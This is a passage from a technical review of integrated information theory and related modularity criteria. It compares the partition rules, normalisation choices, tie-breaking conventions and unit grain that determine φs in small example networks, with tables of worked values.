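| Kind of model | Parameters, ten units together | Parameters, two modules of five | Transitions needed before the whole predicts better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted table | 1,047,552 | 1,984 | about 5.2 million |
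| Units independent given the previous state | 10,240 | 320 | 49,600 |

With a million transitions, one modeller would therefore find two modules and the other a single system in the same network. Kolchinsky and Rocha acknowledge that their criterion depends on the choice of model, and suggest treating that choice as a null model of the dynamics.

### Why the modules grow as data accumulate

Kolchinsky and Rocha applied the criterion to a network of four units that never fail. Two of them follow an OR rule, one an AND rule, and one turns on when a majority of its inputs are on. Units 1 and 2 depend only on each other and themselves, while the other two also receive input from outside their own pair. Using unrestricted tables and equally frequent starting states, they found that the best partition changes three times:

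| Transitions seen | Best partition | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 3 | {1} {2} {3} {4} | 8 |
| About 3 to 4 | {1,2} {3} {4} | 16 |
| About 4 to 215 | {1,2} {3,4} | 24 |
| More than about 215 | {1,2,3,4} | 240 |

The modules grow as N increases because the penalty for extra parameters shrinks, while the error from ignoring an influence stays the same. Units that strongly affect each other and are easy to model together merge early. The two pairs merge late because modeling them separately adds only 0.5 bits of error, while a joint model needs ten times as many parameters. Independent blocks never merge, since a joint model would add parameters without improving the predictions.

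The exact switching points should not be taken too seriously. The approximation is accurate only for large N, so it is unreliable at three or four transitions, as Kolchinsky and Rocha note. They also add a loss in bits to a penalty in nats. With both in the same unit, the last switch would come at about 312 transitions instead of 215.

To get a number that does not depend on N, they define total modularity as the sum of the error that a modeller avoids by starting with small modules and switching at the best moments, instead of using the undivided model throughout. They calculated it for two units that each copy the other with probability p and otherwise keep their own state, and found that it falls steadily as p rises. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, because separate models of independent units remain better however much data the modeller collects.

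### Modules in particular states, and modules under intervention

The loss from separating units depends on how often the network visits each state, so a network can have different modules in different conditions. Kolchinsky and Rocha illustrate this with the swap pair and a pair in which each unit reverses its own state. If all four starting states are equally frequent, the swap pair soon becomes one module, while the reversing pair always remains two.

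If both pairs start only in 01 or 10, they both alternate between these two states. Each unit's next state is the opposite of its present one, so a separate model of each unit predicts perfectly, even in the swap pair. The criterion therefore finds two modules in both networks, although the units of the swap pair still influence each other.

The causal version of the criterion corrects this by changing the data the modeller learns from. During training, someone sets the network to every state equally often. The models then have to predict from the states of interest, in this case 01 and 10:

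causal risk ≈ stochastic interaction + Σ D(block in the states of interest ‖ block under intervention) + d / 2N

The added term is the divergence between how a block behaves in the states of interest and how it behaved during training. After this training, separate models of the swap pair's units can predict no better than even odds. The total loss is 2 bits, so with enough data the causal criterion joins the units. A model of one reversing unit predicts as well after this training as before, so that pair stays divided. The causal version keeps IIT's use of intervention while letting the modules depend on the states of interest.

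### What the two views give up

IIT is meant to identify systems that exist independently of any observer, and its exclusion rule prevents these systems from overlapping. Biehl's entities do overlap, and no rule selects the strongest. But whether a pattern is an entity does not depend on how it compares with overlapping patterns, so a pattern that is an entity in one history is an entity in every history where it occurs.

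The pattern view also drops the requirement that the parts of a unit act on one another. It uses only the probabilities of events, which depend on how often each starting state occurs, and does not test separately for causation. Two units that show the result of the same coin toss form a new entity, with a value of 1 bit, at every step, although neither affects the other.

When one unit does influence another, neither view requires influence in return. IIT gives a φs of zero to the pair in which unit A keeps its own state and unit B copies A, but on the pattern view, A's state and the copies of it in B belong to one entity. Kolchinsky and Rocha's criterion also joins the two units once there are enough data, because a model of B alone leaves out A's effect on B.

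Kolchinsky and Rocha's modules do not overlap, because a partition places each unit in exactly one block, although they suggest allowing overlap as an extension. They give up the claim that a network has one correct division. Two modellers with different amounts of data can divide the same network differently, and each division can be the best one for its modeller. Kolchinsky and Rocha present this as a deliberate change of perspective, from modularity as an objective property of a system to modularity as an aid to prediction. They add that if scientists and organisms learn in a similar way, they may see modules partly because assuming modules makes the world easier to learn.

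## Which partition should count, and how cuts of different sizes are compared

Kolchinsky and Rocha can compare large modules with small ones because every module takes a certain amount of data to learn. IIT and the statistical measures involve no modeller, so they need another way to compare a cut that splits off one unit with a cut that divides a network in half. Researchers have proposed several methods, which can give very different values for the same network.

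### Why the smallest loss can mislead

The simplest rule is to take the cut with the smallest loss. This rule tends to favor cuts that split off a small part because, as Mediano and colleagues point out, two parts can share no more information than the smaller part can hold. Splitting off a single binary unit therefore never loses much information, however closely that unit works with the rest. Balduzzi and Tononi note that losses also tend to grow with the number of parts.

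The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an extreme case in his 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. Each unit in his system can take a large number of values, and the next state is the present one multiplied by a matrix. He chose the matrix so that every group of units depends as much as possible on every other group. With 100 units, splitting off one loses 2 units' worth of information, 1 in each direction, while dividing the system in half loses 100. The system has no weak point, but it appears barely integrated when integration is measured by the smallest loss.

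Mediano and colleagues cut systems only into equal halves in their simulations. This works for comparing formulas, but it misses any weak connection between parts of unequal size, such as the one between three closely connected units and a loosely attached fourth.

One advantage of choosing the cut with the smallest loss is that tied cuts all have the same loss, so it doesn't matter which one is picked. Under the rules that correct for size, tied cuts can have different losses.

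### Two parts, with a correction for size

In 2004, Tononi allowed only cuts into two parts and divided the loss across each cut by the maximum entropy of the smaller part. The cut with the lowest result is the weakest link, and the integrated information is the loss across that cut before the division. Nearly all later versions of the rule also use the normalised loss only to select the cut, and the reported value is not normalised.

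In Aaronson's system, splitting off k units, up to half the system, causes a loss of 2k. The correction for size divides this by k, so every cut scores 2. The corrected score selects the cut, but the integrated information reported is the uncorrected loss, which ranges from 2 to 100 across the tied cuts. It is therefore undefined without a rule for breaking ties.

Aaronson then changed the matrix so that the units form 50 pairs, with both members of a pair always receiving the same value. For a cut that halves the system without splitting any pair, the loss falls from 100 to 50 and the normalised score from 2 to 1. This is now the lowest score of any cut, so the integrated information is 50. Reducing the integration across one cut has thus produced a large, well-defined value, whereas the original system could have been given a value as low as 2. Aaronson calls this a "disturbing non-robustness"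 in the definition.

Reporting the normalised score would remove the anomaly, since that score falls from 2 to 1 as it should. But an Aaronson system of two units would then score the same as one of 100, and the measure would no longer reflect how much information a system integrates. For this reason, IIT's proponents want the final value to be absolute.

### The 2008 rule

Balduzzi and Tononi extended the search to partitions with any number of parts. For a system in state s and a partition P into m parts, the loss, which they call effective information across the partition, is

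loss(P) = D( p(past | s) ‖ p(past of part 1 | s₁) × … × p(past of part m | sₘ) )

where sₖ is the current state of part k. Each part treats its inputs from the others as noise. The normalised loss is loss(P) / N(P), with

N(P) = (m − 1) × the maximum entropy of the smallest part

They also count the undivided system as a partition. Comparing the system with itself would always give zero, so for this partition they instead use the effective information of the whole system, divided by its maximum entropy.

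The noiseless ring of three units, in which each unit copies the one before it, shows how much difference this makes:

| Grouping | Loss (bits) | N(P) | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit from the other two | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three apart | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Undivided | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The undivided system has the lowest normalised loss, so the three-unit ring has 3 bits of integrated information, although some cuts lose only 2. In a ring of four, splitting the units into two neighbouring pairs loses 2 bits, which is divided by 2, while the undivided ring loses 4 bits, which is divided by 4. Both normalised losses are 1. Balduzzi and Tononi break ties by taking the smaller unnormalised loss, which is 2 bits here. Adding a fourth unit to the ring therefore lowers its integrated information from 3 bits to 2.

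Including the undivided system among the partitions limits a system of n binary units to at most n bits. The undivided system's normalised loss is never above 1, so the lowest normalised loss isn't either, and the loss across the selected partition can't exceed its denominator. Griffith's example of a two-unit system with 2.58 bits breaks this limit only because it leaves out the undivided system. When included, the undivided pair has a normalised loss of 2/2 = 1, compared with 2.58/1 = 2.58 for the cut, so the undivided pair is selected and the result is 2 bits.

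A small difference in score can decide which partition is used. Balduzzi and Tononi describe nine units, one of which fires only if the other eight have all just fired. When it fires, the undivided system has 8 bits of effective information, which is divided by 9 to give a score of 8/9. Cutting off one of the eight inputs loses 1 bit, which is divided by 1 to give a score of 1. The undivided system is chosen because its score is lower by one ninth, so the integrated information is 8 bits instead of 1.

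For most of their other examples, Balduzzi and Tononi searched only cuts into two parts, to save computation. They show that this gives a lower bound on the expected value. For instance, the ring of three would have 2 bits instead of 3.

### Cutting everything apart

Arsiwalla and Verschure (2016), in *The global dynamical complexity of the human brain network*, object that normalisation influences the final value even though its only purpose is to select a partition. They propose using the finest partition, with every unit in a part of its own. There is only one such partition, so it requires no search, no normalisation and no rule for ties. Their measure is

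Σ H(past of unit i | present of unit i) − H(past of the whole | present of the whole)

Dividing a part further can only raise this quantity, so the finest partition always gives the maximum. Arsiwalla and Verschure consider that an advantage, because the result then includes all the information the network integrates.

But the maximum can't show whether a network is one system or several. A noiseless ring of four units and two separate swap pairs both get 4 bits, because in each network a unit's present state gives no information about its own past, while the present state of all four units fully determines their past. The finest partition is a reasonable choice for comparing the total interaction in two networks, and Arsiwalla and Verschure used it to compare a map of human brain connections with a randomly rewired version.

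### Dividing by the number of possible connections

IIT 4.0 returns to searching for the weakest cut, with directional partitions into two or more parts and a new denominator. The denominator is the number of connections the partition could sever, which Marshall and colleagues prove is the largest loss it could cause in any network of the same units:

maximum loss = Σ |Sᵢ| × |Xᵢ|

where |Sᵢ| is the number of units in part i and |Xᵢ| is the number of units whose outputs to part i the partition cuts.

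The proof starts with a single unit that has x of its inputs cut by the partition. The unit's probability of reaching the selected state is now an equally weighted average over the 2ˣ possible states of those inputs. In one of these, the actual state, the unit has its original probability p, so the average is at least p / 2ˣ. The logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities is therefore at most x. The units are independent given the previous state, so their logarithms add up to at most the total number of connections cut. Multiplying by the selectivity, which is at most 1, can't raise the total, and neither can taking the smaller of the cause and effect sides.

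A network reaches this maximum if each unit would enter its selected state only when the inputs that the partition cuts have their actual values. For example, separating Griffith's three OR gates cuts six connections, and the network loses 6 ibits when everything is off. A unit that copies one other unit never loses more than 1 ibit, because once the partition has cut its one real input, cutting other possible inputs changes nothing.

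The denominators for a network of eight binary units show how the rules differ:

| Cut, in both directions | 2004 | 2008 | IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit from seven | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Four units from four | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Four pairs | Not allowed | 6 | 48 |
| All eight apart | Not allowed | 7 | 56 |

Under the two earlier rules, an even split can lose up to four times as much information as splitting off one unit and still count as the weaker link. IIT 4.0 corrects less strongly for size, so its limit is about 2.3 times.

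*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* defends the correction with the example of two large groups of units joined by a narrow bridge. A fair comparison should find the bridge, but the uncorrected loss might be smallest for a cut that splits off a single unit. In a network of 20 units, a one-way cut between two groups of ten could sever 100 connections, and a cut of one unit's inputs could sever 19. The rule selects the cut between the groups if its loss is less than about 5.3 times the loss from cutting the single unit's inputs.

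The correction also explains why IIT needs partitions into more than two parts. Marshall and colleagues note that these partitions sever more connections but can still have the lowest normalised loss if the denominator grows faster than the loss. The 2026 refinement in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* keeps the same denominator, although its printed formula has "argmax" where the text describes a minimum. The new ceiling on φs applies only after the partition has been found.

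### Tanabe's noisy ring

Tanabe worked out the consequences of this rule for rings of any size. In a ring of n units, each unit copies the one before it with reliability η (eta), which is above 1/2. If all units are on, they are all on at the next step with probability ηⁿ, and this is the effect state that IIT selects. Cutting a real connection replaces one factor of η with 1/2. If a partition cuts k real connections, the loss is

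ηⁿ × log₂ [ηⁿ / (ηⁿ⁻ᵏ × 2⁻ᵏ)] = k ηⁿ log₂(2η)

The cause side gives the same value. For three units with a reliability of 0.75, each real connection costs 0.75³ × log₂ 1.5, or about 0.247 ibits. The main kinds of cut compare as follows:

| Cut | Real connections cut | Possible connections cut | Loss (ibits) | Loss per possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit from two, one direction | 1 | 2 | 0.247 | 0.123 |
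| One unit from two, both directions | 2 | 4 | 0.494 | 0.123 |
| Three parts, sparing one connection | 2 | 5 | 0.494 | 0.099 |
| Three parts, all connections | 3 | 6 | 0.740 | 0.123 |

The partition that leaves one connection intact cuts the inputs of unit 1, the outputs of unit 2, and both for unit 3. The remaining connection, from unit 1 to unit 2, is one of the ring's three real connections. The rule selects this partition because it has the lowest loss per possible connection, so φs is its total loss, 0.494 ibits. Another cut has half that total loss, but it is divided by so few possible connections that its loss per connection is higher.

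Tanabe proves that the same thing happens in every ring of three or more units. The selected partition cuts exactly two real connections and 4n²/7 possible ones, rounded down. This follows from how many possible connections a partition can cut for each real one. A partition that cuts one real connection can cut at most n²/4 possible ones (0.25n²). With two real connections, the maximum is about 2n²/7 for each (0.29n²), and with three it is at most 7n²/30 for each (0.23n²), so cutting two gives the highest ratio. In a ring of seven units, the selected partition has blocks of two, three and two neighbouring units.

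The denominator counts the connections that a partition would cut in a network where every unit responds to every other. A ring of seven units has only seven connections, but the denominator for its selected partition is 28. The position of the cut therefore depends partly on connections that the ring lacks.

With the 2026 ceiling included, the ring has a simple formula:

φs = min { 2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η }

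The first term grows with reliability and the second shrinks, so φs is highest where they are equal. The maximum is 0.82 ibits for three units, at a reliability of about 0.83, and 0.94 ibits for ten units, at a reliability of about 0.94. As the ring grows, the reliability that maximizes φs approaches 1 and the maximum approaches 1 ibit, while the probability that all units stay on approaches one half. If IIT used the smallest loss instead, the factor of 2 would disappear and the maximum would approach about 0.64 ibits.

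The ring also generalizes Tanabe's comparison of networks that make the same predictions. If every unit copies exactly one unit and no two copy the same one, the wiring consists of one or more closed loops. When all units are on, all such wirings give the same probabilities for the next state. But with n units, only one wiring in n is a single ring, and φs for the whole network is zero in all the others. For ten units, that is nine wirings in ten. The separate loops can still be integrated. For example, a pair of units that copy each other with a reliability of 0.75 has a φs of 0.658, more than the ring of three.

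### When partitions tie

The swap pair's φs of 0.658 depends on how ties are broken. Each of the two one-way cuts loses 0.329 ibits and could sever one connection, while the two-way cut loses 0.658 ibits and could sever two, so all three tie at 0.329 ibits per possible connection. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* selects the tied cut with the largest loss and justifies this by the principle of maximal existence. The 2008 rule selects the smallest loss, which would make φs 0.329.

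The newer rule makes φs jump when the tie breaks. If unit 1's reliability improves from 0.75 to 0.76 and unit 2's stays at 0.75, the probability that both copies succeed becomes 0.57. Cutting the input to unit 2 then loses 0.57 × log₂ 1.5, or about 0.333 ibits, while the two-way cut loses about 0.678, or 0.339 per connection. The one-way cut now has the lowest normalised loss, so φs falls by about half, from 0.658 to 0.333, even though unit 1 has become slightly more reliable. With the older rule for ties, φs would rise smoothly from 0.329 to 0.333.

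The rule for resolving ties can change φs by more than a factor of two. Suppose four units never fail, and each is on if an odd number of the other three were on at the previous step. Cutting even one of a unit's inputs leaves its next state to chance and loses 1 ibit, and cutting the other two loses nothing more. The lowest possible loss per connection is therefore 1/3 ibit. Two partitions tie at this value: cutting all three inputs of one unit, which loses 1 ibit in total, and separating all four units, which loses 4. IIT 4.0 (2023) resolves the tie in favour of the larger total, so φs is 4 ibits, whereas the opposite rule would make it 1. This is a small version of Aaronson's tie.

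The 2026 ceiling makes such ties matter less. Without noise, the four units have a φs of zero. If each unit gives the right output nine times in ten, the tied losses range from 0.56 to 2.23 ibits, but the ceiling is 0.61, so the choice between the two rules changes φs only from 0.56 to 0.61. In the noisy swap pair, the ceiling is 0.83, which is higher than either candidate, so the candidates still differ by a factor of two.

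In a ring of three or more units, the selected partition has a strictly lower normalised loss than any one-way cut, so a small change in one unit's reliability doesn't cause a jump. But the value would still be doubled if IIT allowed only cuts into two parts. The one-way and two-way cuts would then tie at 0.123 per connection, and the tie rule would select the two-way cut, giving 0.494 again.

### Underdetermined values in IIT 3.0

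Ties caused a different problem in IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory. *Computing Integrated Information* (Krohn and Ostwald, 2016) restated its formulas in terms of ordinary probability distributions. For individual mechanisms, IIT 3.0 allowed only cuts into two parts, but these cuts could divide the units' earlier states differently from their later ones. For example, one part could contain unit A's later state and unit C's earlier state. Krohn and Ostwald's version takes the plain minimum across cuts, with no denominator, so a tie between cuts does not affect the value.

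For each group of units, IIT 3.0 selects the set of units whose past the group constrains most irreducibly, and does the same for the future. It then uses the whole probability distribution over that set's states to calculate Φ, the theory's overall measure at the time. If two sets tie, they have the same irreducibility but different distributions, so Φ can depend on which one is used. Krohn and Ostwald call this quale underdetermination, because IIT 3.0 identified the collection of distributions with the quality of an experience.

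An AND gate and an OR gate that each read both units can produce such a tie. If the AND gate is off, the two units can't both have been on. That leaves three equally likely previous states, so each unit was off with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. IIT 3.0 measured differences by the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. By this measure, the AND gate's constraints on its own past, on the OR gate's past and on both together each have an irreducibility of 1/6, so they tie. Similar ties for the other groups multiply the possibilities, and this pair of gates has 83 possible values of Φ, including zero.

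In *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023), Hanson and Walker present an algorithm for finding every value of Φ that the definition allows. They conclude that Φ is not a well-defined mathematical quantity. The four proposed solutions they found in the literature differ drastically from one another.

*Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*, a later review, describes three of the positions. Krohn and Ostwald would choose the tied set with the fewest units, because they hold that a theory should not multiply causes without need. IIT's creators at first chose the one with the most. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (Moon, 2019) argues for choosing by whether a set makes a difference. Size alone cannot settle every case, since choosing the smallest set among the AND gate's possible causes still leaves a tie between the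 AND gate alone and the OR gate alone.

IIT 4.0 avoids the problem for φs by convention. If several cause or effect states tie, the theory selects the one with the larger integrated information, as with partitions. Any remaining ties have equal values of φs, so Marshall and colleagues see no need to resolve them when identifying complexes. Krohn and Ostwald had also recommended separating the amount of consciousness from its quality, which IIT 3.0 combined in Φ. IIT 4.0 partly does this by calculating φs before examining the structure inside a system. The 83 values are therefore an objection to the 2014 measure but not to φs.

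### Do the postulates require this denominator?

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that IIT can plausibly identify consciousness with integrated information only if no other formula is consistent with its axioms. A formula that gives a unique value can still fail this standard, and the denominator used to compare cuts of different sizes is a good test case.

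The integration postulate does determine when a system has no integration. If some cut loses nothing, φs is zero whatever positive number one divides by. IIT's proponents list as a benefit of their rule that φs is zero unless every unit can influence every other, but the same would be true with the 2008 denominator, or with no denominator, if the directional cuts were the same.

The postulate does not specify how to compare cuts that all lose something. The principle of minimal existence could mean choosing the cut with the smallest absolute loss, which would give the noisy ring of three a φs of 0.247 ibits. IIT 4.0 instead chooses the cut with the smallest loss relative to the maximum possible for that cut, but still uses the absolute loss as φs. Both readings fit the principle's wording. The first is simpler and has the advantage that no cut loses less than φs.

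The bridge example supports some correction for size, but not this one in particular. One could instead divide by the number of real connections a partition cuts, rather than the number of possible ones. Every cut of the ring would then score the same, and φs could be anything from 0.247 to 0.740 ibits, depending on the rule for ties. That may be a practical reason to prefer IIT's choice, but it does not come from the postulates. The theorem by Marshall and colleagues also doesn't justify the choice, because it establishes how large the maximum loss is, but not whether one should divide by it.

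IIT's proponents make a stronger case for the form of intrinsic information than for the formula's denominator. They derive that form from three required properties: it must be zero only if the system makes no difference, it must rise when one adds reliable units and fall when one adds noisy ones, and it must concern specific states. Only one measure has all three. They offer no comparable proof for the denominator, so it is consistent with the postulates but does not follow from them.

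This also affects which set counts as one system, because the exclusion postulate compares the φs values of overlapping sets. Suppose a unit of the noisy ring also belongs to another set with a φs of 0.4 ibits. Under IIT's rule, the ring's φs is 0.494 ibits, so it excludes the other set. If φs were instead the smallest loss across partitions, the ring's value would be 0.247 ibits and the other set would exclude it, assuming that set's value stayed at 0.4.

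## How the size and grain of the state space change the answer

IIT 4.0 divides the information lost under each partition by the number of connections the partition could sever, and this number equals the largest possible loss only if every unit has two states. Researchers therefore have to decide what the units are and how many states each has before they compare partitions. These choices determine which states receive equal weight, how much information a cut can destroy, and which groups of parts cannot be cut because they count as a single unit.

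### States that a system never enters

One unreachable state can change a score considerably. In the pair of OR and AND gates described earlier, 01 never arises by itself, because the OR gate (written first) comes on whenever the AND gate does. But 01 leads to 10 if an experimenter sets it, so 10 has two possible causes, 10 and 01, and under the 2023 formula each has a score of

1/2 × log₂ [1 ÷ 1/2] = 0.5 ibits

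If the weight were split equally among only the three states that the gates can enter, state 10 would be the only cause, with a score of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 ibits.

Barrett and Mediano criticize IIT but defend giving all states equal weight, arguing that any other weighting would depend on what an observer knows. Observed frequencies can't replace equal weights, because a system's statistics may change as soon as the recording ends.

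Giving every state equal weight means something different for each choice of units. Suppose we treat two binary units as a single larger unit that is on only when both are on. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) give the larger unit's two states equal weight, so state 11 has a weight of 1/2 and the other three joint states have 1/6 each. If the two units were treated separately, IIT would give all four joint states a weight of 1/4.

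### More states, more to lose

Suppose two units copy each other without error, and each can take k values. The pair has k² joint states and carries log₂ k² = 2 log₂ k bits from one step to the next. As in the binary swap pair, a cut destroys all of this information. With 1,024 values per unit, the loss is 20 bits, compared with 2 for the binary pair, although the wiring is the same.

The 2026 ceiling on φs slows this growth but does not stop it. Suppose each unit copies correctly with probability p and otherwise takes any of the other values with equal probability. If IIT's formulas applied to units with k values, the pair's φs would be

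φs = min {2p² log₂(pk), −2 log₂ p}

| Values per unit | Loss without noise (bits) | Highest φs at the best p (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.21 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 2.69 |

The denominator would also have to change. Cutting one connection from a k-state unit can remove up to log₂ k ibits, so in a network whose units have different numbers of states, counting connections would no longer give the maximum loss.

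### Two unrelated units described as one

Choosing larger units can make integration appear where there is none. Take two binary units that each keep their own state with probability 0.75. Neither influences the other, so the pair has a φs of zero. Now describe the pair as one unit with four states. It stays in its current state with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. A single unit can't be cut, so the 2026 formulas give

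φs = min {0.5625 × log₂(0.5625 × 4), −log₂ 0.5625} = min {0.658, 0.830} = 0.658 ibits

This equals the φs of two units that copy each other with the same reliability. It is also higher than the φs of either keeper alone (0.415 ibits), so the search for complexes would select the four-state unit over the two real ones. Three unrelated keepers described as one eight-state unit would have an even higher φs of 0.740 ibits.

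*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* anticipates this problem, and requires units to be integrated themselves so that nobody can "make something out of nothing".

### IIT's conditions on larger units

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues turn this requirement into exact rules. They start from micro units, the smallest that anyone could manipulate and observe, and build larger units by combining several micro units, several time steps or both. A larger unit must meet four conditions:

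- It has exactly two states.
- The parts it consists of have a φs above zero when treated as a system.
- This φs is higher than that of any valid system one could build from the same material at the same or a finer time step. (The paper calls this being "maximally irreducible within".)
- It shares no micro units with the system's other units, including any outside units that carry its influence over several time steps.

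The four-state keeper fails the first two conditions. Limiting it to two states would not help, because its parts would still have a φs of zero.

Marshall and colleagues justify the first condition by pointing out that extra states bring in mechanisms at the smaller scale. Distinguishing these states requires a mechanism inside the unit, which a cut between larger units doesn't affect, so the unit would contribute causal power that belongs to its parts. The condition also rules out the growth with k described above.

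The third condition deals with parts that are only weakly connected. In one example, four units form a square, and each is strongly influenced by its horizontal neighbour. Each unit alone has a φs of 0.024. If vertical neighbours do not interact, a vertical pair has a φs of zero. If a unit that is on raises its vertical neighbour's chance of coming on by 0.01, the pair's φs rises to 0.005, which passes the second condition but fails the third. The pair qualifies when the increase is 0.25.

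Unlike a complex, a unit only needs a higher φs than the candidates inside it. Marshall and colleagues explain that a unit's outer border should be the one that maximises the φs of the whole system. Earlier versions of IIT tested only the system and let partitions cut through its larger units. This limited how far larger units could be misused, but it contradicted the claim that the system consists of those units.

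Several mappings from the parts' states to the larger unit's two states are usually possible. Two binary units allow 14 mappings when observed over one step and 65,534 over two. IIT selects the mapping, units and time step that together give the highest φs.

### When a coarser grain wins

The smallest example has two units that behave roughly like AND gates. If both are off, each turns on with probability 0.05. If one is on, the other's probability rises to 0.06. If both are on, each stays on with probability 0.95. When both are off, neither unit has any φs alone, but the pair has a φs of 0.005.

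Now combine them into one unit that is on only when both are on. When this unit is off, the pair is in 00, 01 or 10, and averaging over these gives a probability of 0.9972 that it stays off. When it is on, it stays on with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. The larger unit therefore keeps its state very reliably. The cause side gives the lower score:

0.9972 ÷ (0.9972 + 0.0975) × log₂ (0.9972 ÷ 0.5473) = 0.788 ibits

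The larger unit scores about 150 times as high as the pair because the smaller units' individual errors rarely change its state, and because it has no parts left to partition.

These values come from the 2023 formula. The 2026 ceiling reverses the result because a unit that stays off with probability 0.9972 has a differentiation of only 0.004 ibits. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* reexamines the pair while varying p, the probability of coming on when both units are off (1 − p is the probability of staying on), and reports that the larger unit has the higher value only when p is above 0.096. The crossover seems to be nearer 0.056 when calculated from the paper's probabilities and formulas, but with either threshold the smaller grain has the higher value in the original example.

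Marshall and colleagues give two more examples. In one, four units form two pairs, and each unit comes on mainly when both members of the other pair are on. Each pair becomes a larger unit that is on when both its members are. In the other, eight units form two mirrored groups of four, and each group takes its state from a single output unit over two time steps. The last column applies the ceiling to the same mappings:

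| Example | Highest φs, small units | φs, larger units (2023 formula) | φs, larger units (with ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units as one | 0.005 | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| Four units as two | 0.044 | 1.004 | 0.020 |
| Eight units as two | 0.135 | 1.118 | At most 1 |

The result also reverses in the four-unit example, although another mapping of the same pairs might do better. The eight-unit example remains open, because the ceiling only guarantees that two binary units never exceed 1 ibit. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* predicts that larger units will often have more differentiation than their parts, since many small-scale patterns can produce the same larger state. The opposite happens in the first two examples, because grouping three joint states as "off" makes staying off almost certain.

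The conditions also make φs jump, so a negligible change in how the units influence each other can decide whether a larger unit exists. In the two-unit example, the only influence that counts while both units are off is the rise from 0.05 to 0.06. If that rise were removed, the pair would have a φs of zero and couldn't form a larger unit. Any rise, however small, lets the pair qualify, and the highest φs under the 2023 formula then jumps from 0 to about 0.79. The ceiling reduces this jump, but it is still about 0.14 at p = 0.3.

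### Units with more than two states

Biologists often need more than two states per variable. For example, a protein may act on one target at a moderate level and on another only at a high level. Gomez, Mayner and colleagues (2020) extended the PyPhi software to such variables in *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements*, using the 2014 version of IIT and its overall measure Φ.

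One study generated 1,000 random networks of each of several types. Some types shared transition probabilities but divided the states into units differently. For example, a 16-by-16 table can describe either four binary units or two four-state units. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour and carry the same information from one step to the next. Their Φ values were correlated but not equal, because the two descriptions allow different cuts and different groups of units.

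Average Φ was higher with more states per unit when the number of units was fixed. When the total number of states was fixed, larger units left fewer groups that could have causes and effects of their own. As a result, the total number of states did not predict how network types ranked by average Φ.

Gomez and colleagues also tested ways of converting a model with more than two states per variable into a binary one. Their example was a small regulatory network around the tumour-suppressing protein p53, with one three-level variable and two binary ones. The network has 12 states, but replacing the three-level variable with two binary units produces 16. A standard conversion leaves the transitions of the four extra states undefined because those states correspond to nothing in the original model. IIT needs these transitions because it gives every state equal weight, and there are 65,536 deterministic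 ways to assign them. Two newer conversions assign them by rule, but neither reproduced the original Φ. With one, there were still no irreducible groups larger than a single unit, while the other added many such groups and raised Φ.

Under the conditions in *Intrinsic units*, a three-level variable can't be one of the units that make up a complex, though it can still be useful to an experimenter.

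### How high φs can go as systems grow

Under the 2023 formula, the maximum φs of n binary units is n(n − 1), the number of possible connections between different units (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024, *Upper bounds for integrated information*). Griffith's three OR gates reach this limit of 6 ibits when all are off, because every partition ties at 1 ibit per connection and the tie-breaking rule selects the one with the largest loss.

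The 2026 ceiling lowers the limit sharply. Let P be the probability of the selected effect. The chance level averages over 2ⁿ present states, one of which is the actual state, so it is at least P/2ⁿ. Specification is therefore at most P × n, while differentiation is −log₂ P. Since φs can't exceed either, its limit is the value at which they are equal:

nP = −log₂ P

| Binary units | Limit, 2023 formula | Limit with 2026 ceiling | Best intrinsic information in the idealised systems |
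|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 30 | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 90 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 4.48 | 4.43 |

The last column shows the idealised systems from *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* described earlier, which come close to the limit as n grows. Doubling the number of units raises the limit by less than 1 ibit, so 100 billion units could have a φs of at most about 32 ibits. Large systems can still be selected as complexes, but size now helps far less than it did under the 2023 formula.

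In the 2023 theory, IIT's Φ, which adds up the integrated information of the structure inside a system, has no such modest limit. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi show that a group of units can have at most as many ibits as there are possible connections between the group and the units it constrains. Adding these maximums for all groups in a system of N units gives an upper bound of (N²/2) × 2ᴺ. For ten units the bound is 51,200 ibits, whereas their joint state can hold only 10 bits of Shannon information. No system of two or more units reaches the bound, because when one group reaches its maximum, the groups inside it and around it cannot reach theirs over any of the same units. Φ also includes relations between groups, and five units allow more than two billion relations. The growth of Φ does not affect the boundaries between systems, which depend only on φs.

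Upper limits do not show how a typical large system behaves. In *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) studied a model with infinitely many binary units, each influenced by the average state of all the others. A parameter J sets the strength of this influence. The model has a critical point at J = 1, above which most units settle into the same state and their average is no longer zero.

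Aguilera and Di Paolo measured only effects and followed them over many time steps. They used the earth mover's distance to measure the loss from each cut, and took the smallest loss without normalising it. The weakest cut in this model isolates one unit. In a network of N units, it removes about 1/N of the input to every other unit, and these small changes add up to a finite total. Integration per unit therefore falls to zero as the network grows, except near the critical point, where the total grows without limit. Their approximation gives a total of about 4 at J = 1.01 and 43 at J = 1.0001. They suggest that living things may need to stay near such points to remain integrated as they grow. The result depends partly on the lack of normalisation.

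They also found that IIT's practice of replacing every unit outside a group with random noise can mislead in large systems, because it shifts the critical point. They let those units run normally instead, then compared an "agent" whose units influence one another with an environment whose units influence only the agent. Near the critical point, the agent alone is more integrated than the agent and environment together if the coupling between the two is below 1, and less integrated if it is above 1.

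### Three problems with defining the measure for real systems

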